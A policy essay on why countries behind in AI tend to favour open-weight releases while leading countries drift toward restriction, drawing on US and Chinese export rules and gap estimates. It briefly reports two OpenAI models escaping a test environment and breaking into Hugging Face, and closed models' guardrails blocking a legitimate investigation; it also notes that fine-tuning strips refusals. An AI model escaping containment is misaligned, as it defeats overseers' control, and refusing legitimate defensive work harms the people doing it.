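# Why states behind in AI favour open weights and states ahead drift toward restriction

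## Open weights and the ways a government can support or restrict them

Many observers of AI policy think governments encourage freely downloadable AI models while their country is behind its rivals, then start restricting them once it has caught up or moved ahead.

China is the usual example. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, traces speculation that Beijing would make its companies stop releasing open weights to January 2025, when a strong free model from the Chinese start-up DeepSeek surprised foreigners. The companies have kept releasing them despite continued predictions of a crackdown. Techstrong TV's *When the Have-Nots Become the Haves* extends the claim to any nation with strategically important AI and cites American export controls on cryptography and semiconductors as precedents. Judging this broader claim first requires definitions, because "open"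 covers several practices and "restrict" covers even more.

### Closed, open-weight and open-source models

A trained AI model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, plus a comparatively short plan for combining them. Training sets the weights by running many examples through the model and adjusting the weights slightly each time to improve the output. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the weights and plan together "are the entire, functioning model". Anyone who has both, and a big enough computer, can run the model and keep training it.

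Claude Fable 5, which the American company Anthropic released in 2026, is a closed model. Users send it questions over the internet and get answers, but the weights stay on servers that Anthropic controls.

Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is an open-weight model, which means anyone may download its weights. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, recorded its release in July 2026, with 2.8 trillion weights in 1.56 terabytes of files. Open weights can still come with conditions. Moonshot wrote its own licence for K3. Its licence for the earlier Kimi K2 required any business with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, to display the model's name in its product.

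A fully open-source model is released with its training data and training code as well as its weights. One example is K2 Think V2 (unrelated to Kimi K2), released in January 2026 by LLM360, an initiative for fully open models. The European Open Source AI Index's *K2* lists download addresses for all three. The Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) in Abu Dhabi develops the series. MBZUAI's *K2-V2* explains that developers who have only the weights cannot reproduce a model or audit how it was built.

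The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, has also defined open-source AI. According to its *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions*, a developer must release the weights, the code and all the training data it can legally share, and must describe the rest of the data in detail. When volunteers tested the definition on existing models, Llama 2 from the American company Meta and Mixtral from the French company Mistral both failed. Falcon, from a research institute in the United Arab Emirates, would probably have passed under a different licence. Governments that promise support for "open source AI" usually mean any model whose weights people can download, whether or not the developer releases the training data.

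### What publication changes

A developer that publishes weights cannot take them back, because copies on other people's machines keep working even if it deletes its own page. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) makes this point and adds that publishing weights also lets users get round the safeguards.

Developers try to prevent misuse of a model in two ways. They train it to refuse certain requests, and they run filters and account checks on their own servers. Someone who downloads the weights can run the model without those filters and checks, and can weaken the refusals by training it a little further on new examples (fine-tuning). Users of closed models also find "jailbreaks", prompts that get past the safeguards, but the provider can fix the weakness or ban the user, while the publisher of an open model can do neither once someone has downloaded the weights.

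Weak safeguards sometimes help defenders. In July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) recounts that Hugging Face's engineers first tried to investigate with closed models, but the guardrails blocked much of the work because it resembled an attack. The engineers then used a version of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. American Action Forum's *Rethinking the Open-source AI Debate* adds that this let them keep sensitive data inside the company.

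The third change is that users can run the model offline, on their own machines, and no provider can switch it off. By contrast, in June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep foreigners away from its two newest models. The company could not check every user's nationality, so it disabled the models for all customers worldwide (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). The next day, according to Lawfare, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 and advertised it as a model without borders.

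This kind of independence requires hardware that can run the model, and the largest models need a lot of it. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong et al., 2025) describes Chinese model families that range from about a billion weights, few enough for a smartphone, to a trillion, which need powerful computers. Kimi K3's files would fill the memory of about a hundred ordinary laptops with 16 gigabytes each. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* lists 104 billion weights as active at a time, which reduces the amount of calculation, but the machine still needs access to all the weights. A small firm that wants K3 will therefore probably rent it from a cloud company, and someone can then cut off its access. *Beyond DeepSeek* raises this concern about countries that use an open model through a foreign firm's cloud. Huawei, for instance, has marketed DeepSeek's models to African customers as part of its own cloud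 service.

A government cannot recall open weights once they are released, but it can reverse its policy and block later releases. Foreign users would then keep the models they already have but lose access to newer ones. Because models become outdated within months, that access may be most of what they wanted.

### Seven instruments

Governments have used or considered the following instruments, which run here from the most supportive to the most restrictive.

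- Funding: the state pays developers, or pays for the computing centres and the education on which they depend. China has mostly done the latter, according to Meinhardt and colleagues, though some local governments now give money to groups that work with open-source communities.
- Public purchasing: state agencies adopt open models and so bring them customers and a reputation. By March 2025 at least 72 Chinese local government agencies had built DeepSeek's models into their systems. A government can also turn this round and bar its agencies from using certain models.
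- Diplomacy: a government presents open models to other countries as a form of help and writes support for them into international declarations, as China did in its Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025.
- Registration: the developer must inform an authority of a transfer but needs no permission. Chinese law asks for this after the signing of a contract for ordinary technology, as Clifford Chance's *The Legal Landscape for Artificial Intelligence in Mainland China* explains. Since 16 October 2026 China has also required it in advance for some transfers of listed technologies, EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026) reports.
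- Review before release: an agency examines a model, or the terms of its release, before the public gets it. NTIA's *Policy Approaches*, from an agency of the US Commerce Department, describes a strict version in which publication has to wait for official approval, and a staged one in which access widens as the developer learns how people use the model. The review that the United States set up in 2026 is voluntary, and Hess (2026), in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, reports that it exempts American open-weight models.
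- Export licences: the developer must obtain permission before the technology goes to foreigners. In the United States the Commerce Department can impose this on a single company by letter, with immediate effect and no public consultation, as Lawfare explains.
- Prohibition: the state forbids the transfer outright. Chinese law keeps a separate list of technologies that nobody may export.

All of these measures act on a country's own developers, but a government can also act against foreign models in its home market. American Action Forum describes proposals inside the Trump administration to put Chinese developers on a trade blacklist, issue warnings about them and press American companies to stop using their models. According to the consultancy Trivium China, in mid-2026 Beijing was moving to limit the spread of Chinese open models abroad, while Washington was moving to limit their spread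 in the United States. The two moves should be counted separately, because a leading state that keeps out a rival's free product is protecting its market and may be happy for its own companies to publish their weights.

### Moving the weights and giving access

Export licences raise the problem of defining what counts as an export. A customer abroad who downloads Kimi K3 receives a file that the developer cannot take back, whereas one who puts a question to Claude receives only text. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) describes the second case as access to a capability without possession of the technology.

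It is disputed whether American law can treat access as an export, and the Harvard Law Review doubts that it can. The rules the Commerce Department applied in June cover the "release" of technology to a foreigner. The department explained in 2016 that a release has to reveal the technology and that potential access is not enough. It has also classed cloud computing as a service outside these rules. Handing over the weights themselves, however, probably is a release.

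The government's best reply is that customers can distil a closed model. They can send it an enormous number of questions and train another model on the answers, so access gradually becomes something like a transfer. Harvard Law Review counters with an analogy to ordinary software. Engineers can, with effort, reconstruct a program's source code from the version that a computer runs, yet the rules do not count giving that version to a foreigner in the United States as an export. The analogy holds only if distillation takes similar effort. Anthropic has complained repeatedly that Chinese laboratories extract capabilities from its models this way, which suggests that the laboratories find it worth the effort.

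American law has treated published weights more leniently than closed ones. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that required licences to export certain advanced closed weights but, as *The Open-Weight Paradox* points out, excluded published weights. Publication makes weights available to everyone, including the buyers the rule aimed to stop, but Reddie gives a practical reason for the exclusion, which is that nobody can contain a model's spread after publication. The Trump administration rescinded the rule in May 2025.

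China's commerce ministry has proposed export licences for some AI technologies. In 央视新闻's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), an interview carried by the state broadcaster, the ministry's spokesperson said the test is whether a restricted technology moves from inside China to somewhere outside it. A company would need a licence to install a restricted model on a customer's premises abroad, but not to keep the model in China and let the same customer use it through an app, a website or a programming interface. Open publication would count as an export under the draft, but permission would be granted almost automatically.

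In 2026 Washington applied export law to access and had no licence rule in force for published weights, while Beijing drafted rules for transfers but not for access. Anyone who counts both as "export controls on AI" will miss that the two governments did nearly opposite things.

### Who decides

In most cases a company decides whether to publish a model's weights, within limits that the state sets. DeepSeek grew out of a private hedge fund and seems to have had little or no direct state support, according to Meinhardt and colleagues. China's premier invited its founder to a government symposium only after the company had become well known. Meinhardt and colleagues also list motives for publishing that require no instruction from Beijing. Researchers want standing among their peers abroad, and companies want many users to whom they can sell other services. Competition pushes companies to publish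 as well. The head of Baidu, one of China's largest technology companies, had been a prominent defender of closed models until the success of free ones pushed the company to publish its own in June 2025.

The state can still influence what companies release. Meinhardt and colleagues mention reports that some DeepSeek executives face travel restrictions, and Trivium China discusses reported talks between the commerce ministry and three large developers about export controls. But a company may stop publishing because it wants more revenue, and a government may write new rules without changing what companies release. It is therefore risky to speak of "China's open-source strategy", or America's, as if one planner had chosen it. A company's turn toward closed models is evidence about its government only where a law, an order, a contract or a credible report of pressure connects the two. Company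 and government decisions are harder to separate when the developer is itself a public body, as MBZUAI is.

The claim can be tested against four countries. Chinese companies make most of the capable open-weight models, according to *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026). In a single speech in July 2026, China's leader, Xi Jinping, called both for encouraging open source and for keeping AI secure and controllable. The United States has the strongest closed models, and in June 2026 its government restricted two of them but did not restrict open ones. France is home to Mistral, which in December 2025 had one of only two non-Chinese models among the 25 top-scoring open models on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes. The United Arab Emirates, a small and wealthy state, publishes models through its own research institutions and includes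 the training data and code with some models.

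## The argument that openness suits those behind and restriction those ahead

The claim that governments change sides on open weights rests on what a country gains and loses when its developers publish a model. A country whose developers are behind gives up little and gains a lot, while a country in the lead would lose more, both in income and in security. If this is right, a government's policy should change as its country's position in AI changes, even when nobody in the government has changed their mind about openness.

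### What a trailing state gains

Developers that publish their weights get free help from outsiders, who fine-tune the weights for their own tasks and often publish the results. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) compares official releases with their fine-tuned descendants on standard tests of reasoning and knowledge. In every size class, the best descendants repeatedly matched or beat the official model. Their advantage shrank as model size increased, so a country that publishes very large models like Kimi K3 should expect less of this help.

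Laboratories in the same country also learn from each other's releases. *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy, 2026) quotes Kai-Fu Lee, founder of the Chinese company 01.AI, who compares this to a study group in which nobody formally collaborates but everyone builds on what the others have published. Lee also says that Chinese companies share because they could not win with closed models.

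Free models also spread quickly. Luong (2026), in *Two Loops*, a paper for a commission that advises the US Congress on China, counted more than 100,000 models on Hugging Face that developers had built from Alibaba's Qwen family. Kotasthane and colleagues cite a study of OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many models, which found that Chinese open models' share of its traffic rose from 1.2 percent in late 2024 to nearly 30 percent a year later. OpenRouter's customers shop around between models, so Chinese open models' share of all AI use is probably much lower. The attention also helps with recruitment, and Webster counts talent and investment among the things Chinese start-ups hope to attract by publishing.

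Widespread use of a country's open models can give it influence over technical standards. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, cite Zhang Huibin, a Chinese law professor who expects countries that adopt Chinese open models to also accept the accompanying standards and norms, which he calls "using technology to carry rules". Open weights also benefit China's chipmakers, because they can adapt their hardware to a model whose weights they have.

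Cheung and Wang also stress that a ministry, bank or army gains independence from foreign suppliers by running a model offline on secret data. But this is a better argument for having the weights than for publishing them, because a government can obtain a domestic developer's weights by contract or by order without letting the rest of the world download them. Publication matters more to countries that have no such developer.

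The remaining benefit comes at a rival's expense, because a free model that is good enough for most jobs limits what the leading American developers can charge for theirs. Kotasthane and colleagues argue that this leaves those developers less money to train the next generation. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) offers some support, citing evidence from one online marketplace that the shares of open and closed models move with their relative prices and capabilities, as one would expect if customers treat them as substitutes. Kotasthane and colleagues acknowledge, however, that businesses still pay high prices for the newest American models.

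### What a leading state would give up

The developer of the world's best model can charge a high price because nobody else has a comparable one. If it published the weights, any cloud company could offer the same model and compete on price. The developer would lose most of that income, and its country would lose some of the tax revenue and research spending that the income supports.

Publishing the weights would also give rivals a capability they lack. R Street Institute's *Model Panic* describes how this worry has grown in Washington since DeepSeek's release in January 2025, as policymakers have come to see openness as a way for adversaries to advance cheaply. The institute itself thinks the fear is helping China.

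A trailing state gives up less revenue and takes on less security risk by releasing its models' weights. Few customers will pay much for a second-rate model, and the strongest rival already has a better one. A senior engineer at Z.ai told Cheung and Wang that most people lack the computers to run the largest Chinese models at a scale that could threaten China, and that the United States, which does have them, also has stronger models.

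### Where the idea comes from

The commercial part of the argument goes back to the programmer Joel Spolsky's essay *Strategy Letter V* (Joel on Software, 2002), which sought to explain why profit-seeking companies were paying people to write free software. Spolsky argued that demand for a product rises when its complements, the other products people buy with it, get cheaper. Petrol, for example, is a complement to cars. A company therefore benefits from turning its complements into commodities, which many sellers offer in much the same form at a price close to cost.

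Spolsky gives several examples. Microsoft licensed its operating system to many computer makers. Competition among them made computers cheap, and every computer needed an operating system. Netscape gave away its web browser to sell server software. IBM funded open-source business software because it was becoming a consulting firm, and companies that install such software need consultants.

The same reasoning applies to companies that sell the computing power AI models run on. Alibaba is one such company, and its chairman, Joe Tsai, has said that open models raise demand for computing power. *Openness in AI and downstream governance* (2025) identifies a similar benefit for Google, where openness brought customers to its specialised AI servers.

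But Spolsky's principle differs from the claim about states. The companies he describes lower the price of products that complement their own, whereas people who talk about "commoditising" AI often mean giving away a substitute for a rival's product. More importantly, the principle depends on what a company sells, not on whether it is ahead. A leading state that also dominates cloud computing and chips could have good reason to want free models.

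Spolsky also describes how the strategy can fail. Sun Microsystems sold hardware, but it promoted free software and developed Java, which let the same program run on any manufacturer's machine. This helped turn both software and hardware into commodities, and Spolsky asked what Sun would have left to sell at a profit. A trailing country with no strong cloud, chip or software industry should ask the same question before it gives its models away, because it may win many users but earn very little from them.

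The political part of the argument is older. Friedrich List, a German economist, wanted tariffs to protect his country's young industries from British competition. He argued in *The National System of Political Economy* that a nation must give up some present advantages to secure future ones, which is roughly the case for forgoing licence fees today. Britain had built its industry behind tariffs and was then recommending free trade to everyone else. Prospect's *Free trade fallacy* quotes List's 1841 comment that whoever reaches the summit "kicks away the ladder by which he has climbed up".

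In *Kicking Away the Ladder*, Chang (2002) extended the accusation to rich countries in general. Britain protected its manufacturers until about 1860. The United States was the most heavily protected economy in the world between its Civil War and the Second World War, and then pressed free trade on poorer countries. President Ulysses Grant had predicted that America would adopt free trade within 200 years, once it had got everything it could out of protection.

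Trade is an awkward precedent for open weights because the roles are reversed. In List's account, the country behind closes its market while the leader advocates openness, whereas with AI models the country behind shares and the leader is tempted to withhold. In both cases, governments recommend whatever suits their current position.

Patents are a closer match. Chang notes that Switzerland had no patent law until 1907 and that the Netherlands did without one from 1869 to 1912, so both could copy foreign inventions freely. Rich countries now urge strong patent laws on poor ones. Here too the free movement of technology suits those who are behind, although the Swiss were copying other people's inventions, whereas DeepSeek is releasing its own. The Dutch example also counts against the argument, because a country near the top would be expected to favour restriction. By Chang's account, the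 Netherlands had reached the technological frontier by the eighteenth century, yet it abolished patents because they conflicted with its belief in free markets.

### Who applies it to AI

Yang Zhilin, the founder of Moonshot AI, made this argument in March 2024, before the company published the weights of its Kimi models. He told an interviewer that if he had a leading model, "open-sourcing it would very likely be irrational". He thought companies that were behind might open-source theirs, or might release a small model to cause disruption. After Moonshot published Kimi K2, Yang described the decision as partly conviction and partly market tactics, according to Kotasthane and colleagues.

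By the summer of 2026 many commentators were applying the idea to the Chinese state. *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (Shen, 2026) reported analysts' warnings that regulation might soon change as models such as GLM-5.2 closed the gap. *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (The Wire China, 2026) argued that openness had suited Beijing so far but that limits might now be necessary. *Will China Keep Its AI Models Open Source?* (He, 2026) perhaps states the idea most clearly: while China is catching up, openness spreads its models and reduces its dependence on Western platforms, but if it takes the lead or comes close, its incentives may shift toward protecting what it has.

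A Techstrong TV presenter gives the most general version of the argument, that the "have-nots" share until they become the "haves". The presenter learned this view of politics as a student some 45 years ago and now applies it to AI. The Strategist's *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all* more cautiously predicts a mixture of open and closed models, and suggests that closing the best ones could make strategic sense if China overtook the United States.

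Kotasthane and colleagues expect China to introduce gradual restrictions from about late 2028, after three changes. The Chinese industry must shrink to a handful of large companies that Beijing can coordinate. Foreign customers must become so dependent on Chinese cloud services that leaving would be costly. And American developers must have lost so much pricing power that further free models would barely reduce it. None of these conditions requires China to have the best model, so the forecast could come true without supporting the simple claim that states restrict when they are ahead. The paper also gives a counterexample in solar panels. China dominates the world industry but has never restricted exports, because it profits only when other countries install the panels.

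The number of people who expect restriction is weak evidence that it will happen. Most of them wrote within a few weeks of each other, reacting to the same few press reports about meetings between Chinese officials and AI companies. Webster, writing at the same time, doubts that a crackdown was ever the natural thing to expect.

### A rule for deciding whether to release

The argument becomes easier to test as a simple rule. A state should favour the release of a model if

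B + E > L + H

B is the benefit from outside improvement and adoption, including talent and influence over standards. E is the income that rivals lose. L is the income from exclusivity that the country's own developers lose, and H is the added harm, including any help to hostile states.

L and H include only the effects a release has beyond those of models that are already free. If anyone can download an equally good model from another country, customers already have a free alternative and enemies already have the capability. Publishing another such model therefore adds little to L or H, however powerful it is.

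The numbers below are illustrative. Nobody has measured these quantities, and a real government would struggle to put income and security on the same scale.

| Model | B | E | L | H | B + E − L − H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trailing state's model | 4 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Leader's best model | 4 | 0 | 6 | 3 | −5 |
| Leader's second-best model | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

The trailing state scores 5 because it gains users and takes income from the leader, while its own model would not have earned much and adds little to what others can already get.

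The leader's best model scores −5 because its developers lose a large exclusive income and rivals gain something they could not otherwise have. E is zero because no foreign company sells anything comparable. This is a simplification, since a free top model would also take customers from foreign companies that sell weaker ones, but even if E were 4, the total would still be negative, at −1.

The drift toward restriction follows from the same sum. Suppose the trailing state catches up while B and E stay at 4 and 3. Its models now earn substantial revenue abroad and can do things that free alternatives cannot, so L and H rise. When L reaches 4 and H reaches 3, the total is zero, and any further rise in either favours restriction.

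Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, offers a more exact way to think about H. Suppose that someone who cannot get a model will find an adequate substitute at a constant rate of λ per year, by building, stealing, distilling or downloading one. The probability that they still have none after *t* years is e^(−λt). If the model adds *q* to their capability, then releasing it today raises the capability they can expect to have at that date by

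q × e^(−λt)

Commey uses an illustrative rate of 0.95 for a well-resourced adversary, at which release adds 39 percent of *q* after one year and only 15 percent after two, because by then the adversary would probably have found another source. An amateur criminal with no other source has a rate close to zero and gains almost all of *q*. H can therefore be small for a rival state and large for criminals, which a single number does not show. A government that worries mostly about rival states will be more willing to release a given model than one that worries about criminals.

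The rule also treats a country as one decision-maker, although the losses and benefits fall on different people. The developer bears most of L, while much of B goes to other companies, and a developer has no particular reason to care about its country's influence over standards. So it may want to keep a model closed when its government wants it open. Commey also describes the opposite problem, in which a company publishes too readily because doing so undercuts a competitor while other people suffer the misuse.

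### The leader's second-best models

In the third case, the leader publishes a model that is good but no longer the best. Customers who will pay for quality have moved on to its successor, and similar models are already free, so L and H are both low, while the benefits remain. A leader that follows the rule would keep its best model closed and open the one below it.

A leader also has a strategic reason to release open models, because if it offers nothing free, developers around the world will get used to someone else's. Daniels and Dohmen (2026), in *Open Models, Soft Power, and the Spectrum of U.S.-China Artificial Intelligence Competition*, want Washington to support open models more strongly, to counter the influence China hopes to gain by spreading its technology. Williams (2026), in *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, warns that the US, by betting on frontier models,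 could be losing ground to a cheaper, open alternative.

OpenAI did something like this in August 2025, though the decision was the company's rather than the government's. It published two models called gpt-oss, the smaller of which needs only 16 gigabytes of memory, and kept its frontier models closed. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) quotes the company's geopolitical reason, that open models made in America help "expand democratic AI rails".

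Other companies have followed the rule less closely. Webster observes that American AI companies keep even their trailing models closed. One likely reason is that L is higher for the company than for the country, since a free old model competes with the company's own cheaper services. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) suggests another reason, using a model in which a developer sells to a customer over two periods and faces a competitor in the second. Openness helps the customer adapt the developer's first model but can also make the competitor's model easier to use, so under some conditions the developer restricts openness to keep the customer from switching.

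A government in the lead may thus promote open models and restrict its best ones without contradiction. Some forecasts for China describe a similar approach. Özcan and colleagues raise the possibility that Beijing will encourage openness up to some level of capability and protect the most advanced models as national security assets. Kotasthane and colleagues suggest that Chinese developers might sell access to a new model first and publish its weights six months later.

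This makes the argument more plausible but harder to refute, because almost any mix of support and restriction will fit it if one decides afterwards which models counted as the best. A fair test has to settle beforehand where a model ranks and whether people can already download one as good. The argument would then fail if a leading government restricted a model no better than those already available for download, or encouraged companies to publish their best models. It would also fail if a trailing government banned the release of a model that added nothing to what people could already download.

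### Four rival explanations

A government may behave as the argument predicts for other reasons. Four are worth considering, and each can be distinguished from the main argument in at least some circumstances.

Company finances may explain much of what looks like national strategy. *Modeling the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (2025) treats openness as a trade of direct revenue for indirect benefits such as reputation. This trade may suit an unknown start-up but not a company with large training bills. Staff within a single firm can also disagree about it. Technicians at Moonshot told a writer for The Strategist in May 2026 that the research team preferred open models while the marketing team wanted the revenue from closed ones. If the main argument is right, companies in the same country should face similar pressures and become more closed as the country nears the lead. If finances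 decide, those companies will make different choices, and some will close their models while their country is still well behind and its government has not intervened. Webster thinks a business decision of this kind best explains why Alibaba kept one of its strongest models closed in 2026.

A second possibility is that governments respond to how dangerous a model is in absolute terms. Huang Li, a Chinese scholar whose work Cheung and Wang describe, wants to ban publishing any model whose weights could help someone make biological or chemical weapons or find weaknesses in computer systems, even if a foreign model could already do the same. Taipei Times (2026) counters that misusing enormous models would still take immense computing resources, though this obstacle is weaker for smaller models.

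The danger explanation is hard to separate from the main argument because a country that catches up usually has more dangerous models as well. They can be distinguished when the gap widens while everyone's models improve, since a trailing state would then have a more dangerous model but a worse relative position. The main argument predicts that the state would keep supporting release, while the danger explanation predicts restriction. If a model leads the world but can do little damage, only the main argument gives a government reason to restrict it.

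Domestic law and politics may matter more than either. The Tony Blair Institute's *Open Source* (2026) reports that the Biden administration's AI strategy focused on closed models, while the Trump administration's 2025 action plan presented open ones as a strategic asset. The United States had the strongest models under both presidents, so its overall lead cannot easily explain the change. But DeepSeek's breakthrough came in the same month as the change of president and weakened America's position in open models, so a supporter of the main argument could say that Washington began to promote open models because it had fallen behind in them.

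Companies also press governments in different directions. When Washington was considering limits on Chinese open models in 2026, Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and others published a statement defending open weights. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) notes that the leading developers of closed models were not among the first to sign. Spolsky's principle would have predicted Nvidia's support, because the company sells the chips on which all these models run. If this kind of politics decides policy, policy should change after elections, court rulings and lobbying campaigns even when the gap between states stays the same. A government also needs legal authority to stop publication, and without it cannot act on an incentive to do so, however far ahead it is.

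The last alternative is that states react to each other's controls. Jin and colleagues measured how often developers forked software projects related to language models, meaning they copied the projects to build on them. Around major American policy events, weekly forks rose by 0.143 per project among those associated with China and by only 0.012 among those associated with the United States. The difference was clearest around controls on advanced chips. This fits the idea that Chinese developers turned to open technology because they feared losing access to foreign technology. But it is a correlation, and it concerns developers' behaviour, not officials'.

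Reaction to the chip controls cannot fully explain support for open-source AI. Jin and colleagues found that both governments were already encouraging it before the controls. A shortage of chips also does not explain which companies publish weights. If Chinese companies released weights because they lacked the hardware to serve customers themselves, those with the least hardware should have been the keenest to do so. Kotasthane and colleagues point out that Alibaba, which has the most hardware, has also been the most prolific publisher.

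If Chinese policy is partly a reaction to American controls, a change in those controls should change it even when the gap stays the same. If Washington lifted its chip controls while China was still behind, open models would become less valuable to Beijing as insurance, and its support for them might weaken. The main argument gives no reason to expect that change. New American controls could also prompt Beijing to restrict its models in retaliation or to gain bargaining power. The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) interprets China's October proposal for export controls as a demonstration that Beijing can stop the flow of models. A government might find such a demonstration useful well before its companies had taken the lead.

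## How to tell who is ahead and whether a government has tightened

Whether a government acted before or after its companies took the lead depends on how one defines the lead. Estimates published in 2026 put China from about three months to two years behind the United States, and they differ largely because they measure different things.

### Months behind on general tests

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the shortest estimate. It uses scores from Artificial Analysis, a company that puts new models through many tests and combines the results. For each open-weight model, Raschka found the day a publicly available closed model had first scored as high. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 337 points, a level Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model,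 scored 323 and was 177 days behind.

China therefore trails by about three months when the best public models of any kind are compared, but leads by about three months among models that people can download. Because the United States is both ahead and behind, a supporter of the claim can explain almost any American policy by choosing between the two measures. These figures can also be used to compare the countries only because the best open models happen to be Chinese and the best closed ones American. If a Chinese company had a stronger model that it kept closed, Raschka's open-weight figures would leave it out.

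The date of measurement matters too, because the lag grows by one day every day until somebody publishes a better open model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November and 93 days behind a month later, although the model had not changed. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) records that Moonshot had been selling access to it since 23 October, and counting from that day gives a lag of 52 days. It is safer to compare models by their lag at release. DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind when it came out in January 2025, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind and K3.1 Pro was 64, which suggests that the best Chinese developers are catching up.

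The gap is longer on other tests. On the research institute Epoch AI's own combined index, open models trailed closed ones by an average of four months between January and May 2026. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* also lists a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture, on which the gap was about seven months in September.

### Cybersecurity

A government that worries about attacks on its banks and power stations may care little about the average over all tests. In October 2026 Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, used a version of Epoch AI's index that covers only cybersecurity. The best open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, scored 160. The estimate of six to seven months comes from comparing it with two OpenAI models, whose scores Mantell and Stewart (2026) give in *The Epoch Brief*: 157 for GPT-5.4, from March, and 162 for GPT-5.5, from April.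 They warn that some scores rest on only a few tests, and that a difference of two or three points can change the estimate by a month.

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) got a similar result in its own evaluations. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that open models lagged by four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. Kimi K3.1 Pro has since performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5, a closed model from June, on three new simulated networks, according to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). The institute concludes that the gap has broadly held, while the models anyone can download have become more capable. A government that reacts to danger would notice that increase in capability even if the gap stayed the same.

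### Computing power

The longest estimate is attributed to Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, who spoke to investors on 20 May 2026, according to OODA Loop's *DeepSeek’s Liang Wenfeng Breaks His Silence*. Cheung and Wang report him as saying that China is two years behind because it has only five percent of America's computing power.

Other accounts of Liang's remarks give different figures. *DeepSeek Founder Says China's Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources* (Zhang) relies on minutes that neither Liang nor the company had confirmed. According to those minutes, DeepSeek believes it is 12 to 18 months behind the leading American companies and has got comparable results with about one-twentieth of their computing power. *DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng says China trails US AI* (Li, 2026) gives six to 18 months for the Chinese industry as a whole. In an unconfirmed Chinese transcript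 of the talk, "two years" is how far Huawei's chips lag behind Nvidia's, and four Huawei chips do the work of one from Nvidia.

One-twentieth is five percent, so a remark about one company may have been repeated as a claim about a country. Liang was also raising money to buy chips, which gave him a reason to stress the shortage. Counting chips by location gives China a higher figure. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, which makes China's share about 14 percent of America's. The United States also leads in spending. By Cheung and Wang's figures, the four largest American technology companies spent at least $350 billion on AI in 2025 and their Chinese counterparts less than $40 billion.

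Computing power is useful for guessing who can train much larger models next year and who can serve millions of customers. Even a correct figure is a poor guide to who has the better model today, since Chinese companies have come within months of the frontier with far less computing power. A government that plans several years ahead might reasonably consider itself behind in computing power while newspapers report that its country's models have nearly caught up.

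### What the estimates leave out

Some strong models never reach the public. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could build sophisticated cyberattacks on its own, and gave it only to trusted organisations that defend software (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*). Raschka counts only publicly available models and notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Officials sometimes know about such models before the public does, so a government may be responding to a gap that outsiders cannot see.

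The choice of tests also favours some developers over others. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks, and found that open models were four to six months behind on benchmarks with public questions and eight to ten months behind on those with private questions. This may be because developers of open models train on the public questions or on very similar material. The private benchmarks may also test different skills, in which case the longer gap would be real but would not be evidence that anyone had gamed the public ones.

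Old benchmarks make whoever is behind look closer to the leader than they are. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* sets the best result of each era at 100 and scores the other models against it. On the benchmarks of GPT-4o's era, DeepSeek V3 had drawn almost level by December 2024, with 94.1 against 95.5. But OpenAI had by then released its first model trained to reason at length before answering, and those benchmarks no longer measured what labs were competing on.

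There are so many tests that almost anyone can find a flattering one. In July, Kimi K3 came first on a leaderboard for the visible parts of websites, where developers judged the results without knowing which model they were seeing. A few weeks earlier, *More 'DeepSeek moments' ahead* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, had cited a Chinese model's second place in coding. Both results are accurate, but they don't show that China had the best or second-best model overall.

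Distillation from a rival's models causes a different problem, because a score shows what a model can do but not whether its developer could have reached that level without the leader's models. American agencies have accused six Chinese companies of training on American models, though analysts told Osmonbekov (2026), in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US*, that this is not the only explanation for the narrowing gap. If a follower depends on distillation, it can get close to the leader but will struggle to pass it, and its government has less homegrown capability to protect than the scores suggest.

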